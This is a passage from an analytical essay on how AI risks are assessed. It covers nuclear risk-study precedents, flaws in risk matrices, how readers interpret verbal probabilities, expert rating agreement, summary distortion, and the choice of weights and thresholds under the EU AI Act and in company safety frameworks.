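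After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven outside specialists to review the study. They included a member of the electricity industry's research institute and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, who was more skeptical of the method than his colleagues. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the error bounds on the accident probabilities were "greatly understated". The reviewers could not determine whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low, because they found mistakes in both directions. For example, the study overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, and understated it by dealing poorly with single events that disable several safeguards at once.

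Lewis and colleagues still called the method sound. They credited the study with mapping many sequences of events that lead to an accident and with showing which kinds mattered most. The study had found that small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error were important sources of risk, and they complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this. Six months after their report, a stuck valve let coolant escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

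The NRC accepted the review. In a policy statement that Chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, the commission said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. It told its staff not to use the probabilities as the main basis for any decision, but let staff use them to compare alternative designs and to rank accident sequences where the data were good enough. However, a danger that analysts have wrongly dismissed will rank near the bottom. The reviewers were not convinced, for instance, that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

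The industry's side disputed the review's conclusion about the total. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, which would mean reactors were safer than the study implied. But it agrees with the study's critics that the study was overconfident, and finds its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

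Von Hippel raised a more basic doubt when he questioned whether the method could ever justify high confidence that meltdowns are much rarer than experience alone can establish. By the rule of three, 300 years of reactor operation without a meltdown would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 100 a year. Any claim of one in a million has to come from the model, so it is only as reliable as the model's list of accidents and its assumptions about which failures are independent.

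The precedent is partly encouraging for quantification, because the NRC did not abandon probabilistic risk assessment and now gives it a major role in regulation, combined with engineering judgement. But Jackson and colleagues point out that the method assumes analysts can specify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. That is reasonable for a plant made of valves and pumps with known failure records, and much less so for a general-purpose AI system that people use for almost anything.

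### Why events rarely settle the matter

Actuaries can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that AI risk modellers can't test their models of catastrophes this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for enough disasters to test a model would defeat its purpose.

Years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one forecaster gives a large epidemic a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.005%. The first forecast implies a 90% chance of ten years without an epidemic, and the second a 99.95% chance. Ten such years would shift the odds between the two forecasts by only about a tenth. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk, but by the rule of three, it would take 300 years without an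 attack to lower that limit to 1% a year. AI will change so much in far less time that data from the early years would be of little use for estimating the risk in later ones.

Forecasts of more frequent harms are easier to check. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Researchers can compare those forecasts with the 2026 total. It is harder to work out how much of any increase AI caused. Jackson and colleagues explain that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part, and that sources differ widely on how much damage an attack did. As more criminals use AI, researchers will also lose the attacks without AI that they need for comparison.

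Modellers can still test parts of a model. After the laboratory experiment with novices, for example, anyone who had used the panel's forecast of 27% in a risk model would have had to replace it with something close to 5%. Such experiments can prove an assumption wrong before a disaster does, but they do not test other assumptions, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest internal checks, such as varying each input to see how much the result changes. A doubtful input's inaccuracy matters less if changing the input makes little difference, but if small changes reverse the conclusion, decision-makers should know before they rely on it. A model can pass these checks and still be badly wrong, because varying the inputs won't reveal a path to harm that the modellers left out. Better documentation would help, and Jackson and colleagues propose recording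 every assumption with its evidence so that modellers can revise the estimate when, say, a more capable AI model appears or criminals adopt a new method.

How much checking a model needs also depends on its use. Jackson and colleagues would accept rough or lower-bound estimates for setting priorities, such as choosing between safeguards, but they ask for conservative upper bounds for enforcing a threshold.

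### How wide is too wide

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), from a group that the University of Oxford convened that year, recommends that assessors quantify AI risks wherever they can. Where the estimates have "unacceptably large error bars", assessors should instead develop scenarios systematically and use them to place a system in a risk tier, which determines the precautions it needs. If that is also impossible, they should fall back on the system's capabilities.

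Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity risk well suited to quantitative estimation because the field has established methods and reporting systems, and because minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones, giving modellers data to learn from. They think the severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate, and that damage to fundamental rights may be qualitative by nature. Treating these risks differently is sensible, and it resembles the advice of Lewis and colleagues, who wanted analysts with poor data to map the accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify".

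The rule depends on the word "unacceptably", and Caputo and colleagues leave the criteria for applying it to future work. A range has no natural width at which it becomes useless. What matters is whether the two ends of it call for different decisions. Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that would halve the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, and is willing to spend $10 million to save a life:

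| Annual chance of the epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Lives the safeguard saves a year | Most it is worth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 5 | 2.5 | $25 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | $5 billion |

The middle half of forecasts in the survey by Parry and colleagues spans a 200-fold range. If the safeguard being considered costs $20 million a year, it is worth buying at either end of that range, so the range is narrow enough to settle the decision. If it costs $1 billion a year, it is worth buying at one end but not the other, so the range is too wide. An assessor therefore can't judge whether a range is too wide without knowing the decision, and should report it even when it is embarrassingly large.

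At present, the company that wants to release a system is usually the one that applies this test. Caputo and colleagues observe that, without regulation, AI companies also set the acceptable levels of risk. A company whose estimate might exceed a limit has a reason to call the range too wide and switch to scenarios, which contain no number to compare with the limit. If the estimate is well below the limit, the company has a reason to overlook how uncertain it is. These incentives would be weaker if the company had to name the decision and the limit before it saw the results, and if outsiders then checked the error bars. In 1975 the NRC praised the *Reactor Safety Study* as "objective and meaningful", and it appointed the group that found the study's error bars far too narrow only after Congressman Morris Udall wrote to express misgivings.

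## Whether qualitative judgement is reliable

When the estimates for a risk are too uncertain to use, Caputo and colleagues propose that assessors fall back on scenarios and risk tiers, which depend on judgement. Studies of this kind of judgement have often found that it performs poorly. But the word "qualitative" covers both ratings and reasoned descriptions, which fail in different ways. A rating such as "medium" compresses information into a single value, as an average does, while a description sets out what could go wrong, for whom and why. Most of the mathematical criticism applies only to ratings. With descriptions, the bigger problems are that readers may interpret the words differently and that information is lost when someone shortens them.

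### Risk matrices

The best-known criticism of ratings comes from Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which examines the mathematics of risk matrices. The simplest matrix has two categories for likelihood and two for severity. A hotel might use one to sort the hazards of an AI booking agent, scoring probability and severity from 0 to 1 and cutting both scales at 0.5. Hazards above 0.5 on both scales are high, hazards below it on both are low, and the rest are medium. With invented figures:

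| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong room type | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | High |
| Leaked card details | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.49 | Medium |
| Misspelt guest names | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Medium |
| Wrong dates | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.14 | Low |

The leak is nearly twice as large a risk as the wrong room type, but it gets the lower rating because its probability is just below the cutoff. The table is certain to rank two hazards correctly only when one is rated high and the other low, since the product is at least 0.25 for the first and at most 0.25 for the second. If hazards are spread evenly across the table, one pair in eight (2 × ¼ × ¼) meets this condition. Cox reports that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example under 10%.

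Cox finds that a matrix can also do worse than a coin toss when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse hazards are rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's example, in which frequency and severity always add up to the same total. Suppose the total is 0.75, as in the last two rows of the hotel's table. A low hazard then has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its product is at least 0.125. A medium hazard has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its product is less than 0.125. Every medium hazard is therefore a smaller risk than every low one, and a manager who followed the ratings would rank each such pair backwards.

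This result is troubling because the pattern is common. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk managers have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. The clinic's frequent outages and rare leaks also fit the pattern.

Official matrices can produce similar reversals. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example of Cox's that uses a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent, but the constant small spills are rated medium because each one is negligible, while the weekly spill is rated high. The higher rating may be justified if 10 pounds in one place does more damage than the same amount in drips, but the assessor should then say so, since the table doesn't show whether anyone considered it.

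It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, and a negative correlation like this can make a matrix misrank risks. Calculated risks in the low band ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, but the infections rated medium still had higher calculated risks than those rated low. The researchers got a reversal only by adding invented hazards that fitted the same trend. One with a risk of 0.21 was rated medium, while a common and mild virus with a risk of at least 3 was still rated low. They advise using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods, and belongs to a research group that is developing one.

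Better design removes the worst errors of risk matrices. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's design rules. The minimum requirement, called weak consistency, is that every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one. This means a top cell can't share an edge with a bottom cell. Points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, but cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so a curve through the shared edge would leave some larger risks in the bottom cell and some smaller ones in the top cell. A matrix therefore needs at least three risk categories.

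Cox adds two more conditions. A small change in a hazard must not move it straight from the lowest category to the highest, and equal risks should get equal ratings as far as the grid allows. Only one three-by-three pattern meets all the conditions. Its left column and bottom row are low, its top right cell is high, and the other three cells are medium.

This pattern still produces errors between neighbouring levels. If the cuts are at one third and two thirds, a hazard with a probability of 0.30 and the maximum severity of 1 is rated low, while one with 0.34 on both scales is rated medium. Yet the first has the higher product of probability and severity, 0.30 against 0.12. Any hazard in the bottom third for probability gets the lowest rating however severe it would be, so such a table is a poor tool for assessing rare catastrophes.

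Many organisations also number their categories and multiply the numbers. Krisper objects that the numbers are only labels, so multiplying them makes no more sense than multiplying "high" by "moderate". It can also rank hazards in the wrong order. If each step on both scales stands for a fivefold increase, a hazard with 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact is about five times as large a risk as one with 2 and 3, but the first scores 5 and the second scores 6. Adding the numbers would give 6 and 5, the right order, because each step multiplies the risk by the same amount. The car industry's safety standard does add them, but Krisper still finds its categories ambiguous. There is no clear border between a situation that occurs "a few times a year" and one that occurs "once a month or more often", and a borderline choice can halve the development effort a product needs.

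People also make mistakes when reading a risk matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, which found that a matrix was not always clearer than plain text. Numbering the categories 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 helped people understand scales with unequal steps. The Winton Centre's leaflet on the research, *The Risk Matrix*, reports that people got 7 of 18 comparisons right with a common design and 11 of 18 with a better one. The participants were members of the public. Professionals may do better, but many people who fill in a matrix at work do so only occasionally.

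### What "unlikely" means

A careful description avoids the problems of a grid, but it usually contains words such as "unlikely", and readers differ enormously in what they take them to mean. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how the public reads such words in medical information:

| Word | Average reading | Range of individual readings |
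|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 0% to 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 0% to 85% |
| Common | 59% | 10% to 100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 20% to 100% |

The individual ranges come from only four of the studies, and their endpoints reflect the most extreme answers. The average values for "unlikely" varied less across studies, from 13.3% to 27%. Even so, the expected loss from an "unlikely" loss of $100,000 would be $13,300 at the lower average and $27,000 at the higher.

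Official definitions help little if readers don't know them. On European drug labels, "rare" means a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, and the average reader overestimates that probability at least a hundredfold. Definitions also differ between organizations. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% at the UN's climate panel and 60% to 90% at NATO.

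Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways to reduce the confusion. They showed 924 volunteers sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5% to 20%. An answer of 1% to 15% shares 10 of the 19 percentage points that the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53%.

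"Unlikely" had the lowest overlap of the four terms tested. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range printed in brackets after the word. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%. Fewer than half of the people who had the link opened it, and the average overlap among those who did was only 44%. An AI developer that defines its risk terms in an appendix should therefore not expect many readers to use the definitions.

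The order of words and numbers also affects how people interpret a probability. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people took "unlikely" to refer to the most extreme outcomes or to ones that never occur, even when "20% chance" followed in brackets. Putting the number first largely removed this tendency.

Forecasters who give numbers can still disagree widely, as the 200-fold range in the outbreak forecasts shows, but they can see that they disagree. Two assessors who both write "unlikely" may have 2% and 30% in mind and never find out. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews found each person fairly consistent in how they use such words, but found large differences between people. Other studies dispute that individuals are consistent.

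### Experts against formulas

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information and reaches a conclusion, with mechanical prediction, in which a formula or statistical table combines the information in the same way every time. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, but it did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

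The usual reply is that an expert may know a decisive fact that the formula omits. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight from his past habits. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can make a better prediction. Similarly, a formula that assessed an AI dropout predictor by its accuracy and error rates would omit the fact that the school's register counts hospital visits as absences, which a school secretary might know.

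Experts also see exceptions to a formula where there are none. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) studies judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some judges therefore had useful knowledge that the algorithm lacked, but letting all judges overrule it mostly introduced mistakes.

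These results apply to AI risk only where there are enough past cases with known outcomes to build a good formula. Hospitals have such cases for missed diagnoses and shops have them for wrongful refunds, so both should be wary of letting staff replace a well-tested prediction with their own impression. A formula for AI-enabled epidemics would have to rely on experts' estimates, and Grove and colleagues' finding doesn't show that those estimates are right. The finding does give some support for having experts estimate each step and a computer combine the estimates, as in Murray and colleagues' risk models.

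### One harm rating or two

AI evaluators often ask experts to give a model's response a single score for harmfulness. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, tested how well experts agree on such scores. Three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise independently assessed responses to 173 questions. They scored each response from 1 to 4 on how completely someone could carry out its instructions, and from 1 to 4 on how much it added to publicly available information. They then rated its overall harmfulness from 1 to 5.

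The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| What the experts scored | α |
|---|---|
| Overall harmfulness | 0.568 |
| Whether someone could carry out the instructions | 0.811 |
| How much the response adds to public knowledge | 0.768 |
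| Composite calculated from the separate scores | 0.832 |

On overall harmfulness, the experts disagreed 43% as much as they would by chance, compared with 19% and 23% on the two separate dimensions. Li and colleagues attribute this to experts weighing detail and danger differently when they judge, for example, detailed instructions for something fairly harmless or a very dangerous idea with no practical details. They therefore built their measure from the two separate scores.

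The comparison is not entirely clean. The same people gave the overall rating last, after assessing both dimensions, and used a different scale for it. The overall rating was also a broader question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of splitting the score from that of defining it more exactly. The composite probably gets some of its agreement automatically. Its formula is

S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

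where E and N are the scores for usability and added knowledge, R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, and H is the severity of the question. Three language models set H by majority vote, so it is the same for all the human raters.

The formula also loses some of the information gained by scoring E and N separately. For the same question, a complete set of instructions that anyone could find in a library (E = 4, N = 1) gets the same result as a new idea that nobody could yet carry out (E = 1, N = 4). A developer would need different safeguards for these, so it should keep the two scores as well as the composite. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the experts are right, since three people with similar training may make the same mistake.

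### What a summary leaves out

Few decision-makers read a full assessment, so a reasoned description often reaches them as a summary, which an AI model may well have written. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how such summaries can affect decisions. They had a language model shorten 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large US companies, each to about 4% of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects were good, neutral or bad.

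The judgement changed in 31.5% of cases when the models read the summary instead of the original. Some of these changes are noise, because the judgement also changed in 7.0% of cases when the models reread the original. For transcripts of investor calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

The summaries mostly kept the headline facts and dropped the ones needed to interpret them. A summary might report that sales rose 12% but omit that the rise came from one exceptional order. Such qualifying facts made up 25% of the facts in the original filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues then added the missing qualifications back to summaries that had changed the judgement. This restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of routine or random facts. Missing qualifications therefore explain part of the damage, but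 most of the changed judgements did not change back.

The experiment used AI models as readers, and people might react differently. It also measured whether the judgement changed, not whether it got worse. Still, the finding should worry anyone who summarises AI risk assessments, because the caveats in an assessment often determine what its results mean. "No unauthorised refunds in 60 tests" and "no unauthorised refunds in 60 tests, all with the server check switched on" could lead a manager to different decisions about switching the check off.

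### Which safeguards work

The best-supported safeguard, which also takes the least effort, is to print a number or a range next to each word for probability. A randomised experiment by Wintle and colleagues supports this, as does earlier work they cite on climate reports. Organisations often resist because numbers can look more scientific than they are. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts objected at first when a colleague introduced numbers between 2004 and 2011, but got used to them and paid more attention to their estimates. In 10 of the 12 patient groups that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority preferred numbers, alone or alongside words.

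The evidence for rubrics, which tell raters exactly what to score, is promising but less conclusive. Li and colleagues' separate scores improved agreement among experts, subject to the doubts above. The researchers also gave AI judges a checklist for each question and let them search for published information. The judges' agreement with the experts on a combined score rose to 0.774, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.407 for the best existing method. Because the judges had both the checklist and the search, it is hard to know how much each contributed. A rubric also can't fix a bad scale, since a team could apply the hotel's matrix with perfect consistency and still rank the card leak below the wrong room type.

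Using several raters reduces random error, but only as far as their errors are independent. If each rater's error has a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, the error of the average of n raters has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging the ratings of three fully independent raters reduces the typical error by 42% compared with one rater. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 18%, and adding more raters can't raise it above 29%. A company that asks three members of the same team, who have discussed the system for months, may therefore gain very little. It should also report how far the raters disagreed, because an average rating hides disagreement, as an average score hides differences between groups.

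The experiment on financial summaries provides some evidence for using several sources. Merging two models' summaries reduced changed judgements from 31.5% to 25.6%. A procedure that compared two models' summaries, checked their disagreements against the original and chose the better-supported one reduced them to 19.5%. But instructing one model to keep caveats and comparisons reduced them to 21.2%, so a better instruction alone gave most of the improvement.

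When assessors record their reasons, reviewers can find mistakes, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did when they questioned the premise about stealth. Cox likewise recommends using matrices only with careful explanations of the judgements built into them. None of these experiments tested whether writing down reasons makes the original judgement more accurate, so the case for doing so depends on how reviewers can use the record afterwards. They need the full record, because a summary may omit a qualification that would have alerted them to a mistake.

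The only way to learn whose judgement deserves trust is to check it against later outcomes. Angelova and colleagues needed outcome data to identify the tenth of judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm. An AI developer could test its own assessors by having them put probabilities on fairly common events, such as a customer reporting a particular fault within three months, and comparing the forecasts with what happens. This would expose badly overconfident assessors, but it would be weaker evidence about their forecasts of catastrophes, because someone who predicts software faults well may know very little about epidemics.

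## Who chooses the weights and thresholds

Even an assessor with accurate forecasts has to decide which events to forecast, how to compare different kinds of harm, and how much harm to accept. These decisions depend on what people value, so checking forecasts against outcomes can't settle them. Risk matrices and safety cases require them as much as expected-loss calculations do, and changing them can change a system's rating even when the system stays the same.

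### The event, the unit and the combination

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, including harm to health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show that each part of this definition has several reasonable readings. They found no official method for calculating the risk.

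A probability needs an event. Suppose a health chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million, and has ten million conversations a year. If the event is harm in a given conversation, its probability is 0.0001%. If the event is at least one harm during the year, and conversations are independent, its probability is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

The company could truthfully report the first figure and a critic the second. The expected number of harms, ten a year, is more informative than either, but someone still has to choose whether to judge safety by total harms or by the error rate. A rival chatbot with the same error rate and a tenth of the users would cause about one harm a year. A health ministry might call the rival safer, while a patient choosing between the two chatbots would see no difference.

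Assessors also have to choose how to estimate the probability of a harm that has never been observed. Its observed frequency is zero, and Gasiola and colleagues point out that using this figure rewards a company for collecting little data. If a regulator required the upper confidence limit instead, companies would have a reason to check more conversations, because each harmless one lowers the limit.

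Measuring severity requires a unit, but people who agree on the unit can still disagree about which accident is worse. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall an example from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. One accident disables a single person for 365 days, and another disables 365 people for one day each. Both total 365 days, but a society may think that each further day harms the same person more than the last. If, for example, harm is the square of the days each person loses, it totals 133,225 for the first accident and 365 for the second.

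The last choice is how to combine probability with severity. Here are three invented systems, with severity on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Severity | Chance in a year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job site that hides some adverts from older users | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Software that marks school exams | 40 | 15% | 6.0 |
| Police tool that matches faces to suspects | 90 | 3% | 2.7 |

A regulator who examines every system with a product above 5 will look at the job site and the exam software. One who starts with harms that are more likely than not will look only at the job site. One who starts with severities above 30 will look at the exam software and will also find the police tool, which the other two regulators miss.

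Gasiola and colleagues favour starting with severity. The regulator compares each system's severity with a threshold and spends money on estimating probabilities only for systems above it. A low probability can then move a system into a less strict category. They argue that the AI Act already works roughly this way. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, however likely harm is in a particular case. They would also weigh the system's purpose and the costs of regulation, since the Act makes exceptions for worthwhile purposes, such as allowing emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons but otherwise banning it there.

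A severity threshold can miss mild harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues themselves give the example of social media posts that each slightly affect a user's mental health. If the assessor rates the severity of a single post, the platform falls below the threshold and nobody estimates how often the harm occurs. Assessors therefore need a rule for which harms to add together before they apply the threshold.

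Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for exploiting these ambiguities to get a system into a lower category. The AI Act creates an opportunity for this because it lists hiring software, for example, as a high-risk use but lets a provider avoid that category by judging that its own product poses no significant risk. Requiring estimates under several readings, as Gasiola and colleagues suggest, would make a convenient choice easier to spot, but someone would still have to decide which reading counts when the estimates differ.

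### A slider that reverses the ranking

A dashboard from September 2026 lets readers make one of these choices themselves. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, scored 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks. They combine a model's safety score s with a measure of its general capability c, both from 0 to 100:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

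Higher scores are better, and the reader sets the weight w with a slider. At w = 0, the score depends only on how safely the model behaved in the tests. At w = 1, it depends only on how incapable the model is, so a model that obeys every harmful request gets the same score as an equally capable one that refuses them all.

Take a capable, well-behaved model with s = 90 and c = 70, and a weaker, less careful one with s = 75 and c = 30:

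| Weight on capability | Capable, careful model | Weaker, less careful model |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 90 | 75 |
| w = 0.25 | 68 | 74 |
| w = 0.5 | 52 | 72 |
| w = 1 | 30 | 70 |

The ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.18. More testing of the two models can't settle whether the weight should be above or below that value. Someone worried about rare but expert misuse has reason to set it high, while someone choosing a homework helper has reason to set it low.

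The dashboard also lets readers replace each item's average score with its worst score across several versions of the same request. This lowers the models' scores by 14 to 37 points. Emmerson and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of failures that averages hide, but chance alone would produce some of it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of five versions independently, it would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), a drop of 31 points.

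Weights can also be set without anyone choosing them. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) analyzes about 136,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, because of who happened to use the site. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. A company that used the overall ranking to choose a model for accounting would be relying on weights that reflect the interests of the site's users rather than its own needs.

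Adjustable weights suit a buyer, who bears the consequences of a bad choice. They suit a regulator much less, because a company could report its score using the weights that make it look best. Readers may also need help with adjustable weights. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

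### Harms without a common unit

Some critics think that no weights would be right, because certain harms should not be put on a common scale. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) makes this case about the first draft of the AI Act. Rights set limits on how anyone may treat a person, and a score from 0 to 100 implies that a company may violate them to a certain percentage. European law treats human dignity as inviolable, so no gain in efficiency can justify violating it. If a police force accepts a 2% error rate in a tool that predicts reoffending, it accepts that some people may be wrongly imprisoned, and each of them would lose a right entirely.

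Orwat and colleagues add that choosing a metric often means choosing a theory of justice without discussing it. One fairness measure requires a system to select the same share of each group, while others compare its error rates between groups. These measures reflect different ideas of what people owe each other, and one that suits school admissions may not suit criminal trials. A privacy metric based on anonymity does not cover the other aims of data protection, such as people's control over what others infer about them.

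The usual reply is that an assessor can rank harms without pricing them. Gasiola and colleagues observe that courts do this whenever they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case, and a long series of such decisions reveals a ranking. Courts sometimes also set a price, as when an EU court awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to another country.

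Ranking harms by severity is enough to set a severity threshold, or to compare two systems if one causes harm that is both worse and more likely. Calculating an expected loss also requires knowing how much worse one harm is than another. The schools that used AI to predict dropouts could agree that removing a child from her parents is worse than sending a family an unjustified threat of a fine, but still not know whether one removal is worse than 1,000 such threats. Numbering the ranks and multiplying them by probability would repeat the error that Krisper found in risk matrices.

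An ordering also doesn't answer the objection about dignity, since enough weight on one side can still outweigh the other. A ban answers it better. Gasiola and colleagues say that harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, yet they also allow a set of requirements to replace a ban when the probability of harm is very low. Orwat and colleagues would probably reject that exception. But a rule that forbade every small chance of violating a right would also rule out most human officials, so some judgement about probability seems unavoidable outside the clearest cases.

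### What the law requires now

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the duties that depend most on its definition of risk. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, and from the European Commission's *AI Act* page:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
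| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
| December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and education |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

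Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The postponed duties include risk management for high-risk systems and the fundamental rights impact assessment. Companies already have to judge probability, however, because one of the bans in force covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities and are "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm.

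The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can spread widely through society. As Emmerson and colleagues note, it doesn't specify which technical tests count as evidence. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, whose measures, under the Act, should be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework (a company's policy for finding, assessing and limiting severe risks) that meets the code's criteria for risk management.

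California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish such a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation.

For high-risk systems in Europe, much of the detail will come from technical standards. A company that follows an official standard gets a legal presumption that it complies with the matching part of the Act, which the Code of Practice can't provide. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 the EU had published only one standard, on quality management. Orwat and colleagues warned in 2022 that these bodies don't represent the public and have little experience interpreting rights. They also warned that if the standards only prescribe procedures,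 companies will choose the acceptable error rates themselves.

### What companies say they will tolerate

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. No company stated how much risk it would tolerate in terms of both probability and severity.

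Some companies quantified severity but not probability. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Since any capable model has some chance of contributing to a disaster, a threshold without a probability would either rule out every release or leave the company to decide privately what probability is acceptable.

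Most frameworks relied instead on capability thresholds with wording such as "meaningful uplift". None set a measurable limit for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI also let the company consider competitors' practices. Under Anthropic's framework, the company might lower its own requirements if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. This reasoning is valid for the risk one company adds, but if every company follows it, no one is responsible for the total risk.

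These scores also depend on weights. Meta got 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind the same score but Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, which may not match what a company does. They work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. Their criteria also assume that a company should state a numerical tolerance, which a supporter of purely qualitative assessment would dispute. The finding that no company states such a tolerance doesn't depend on any weights.

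### Who should set the limit

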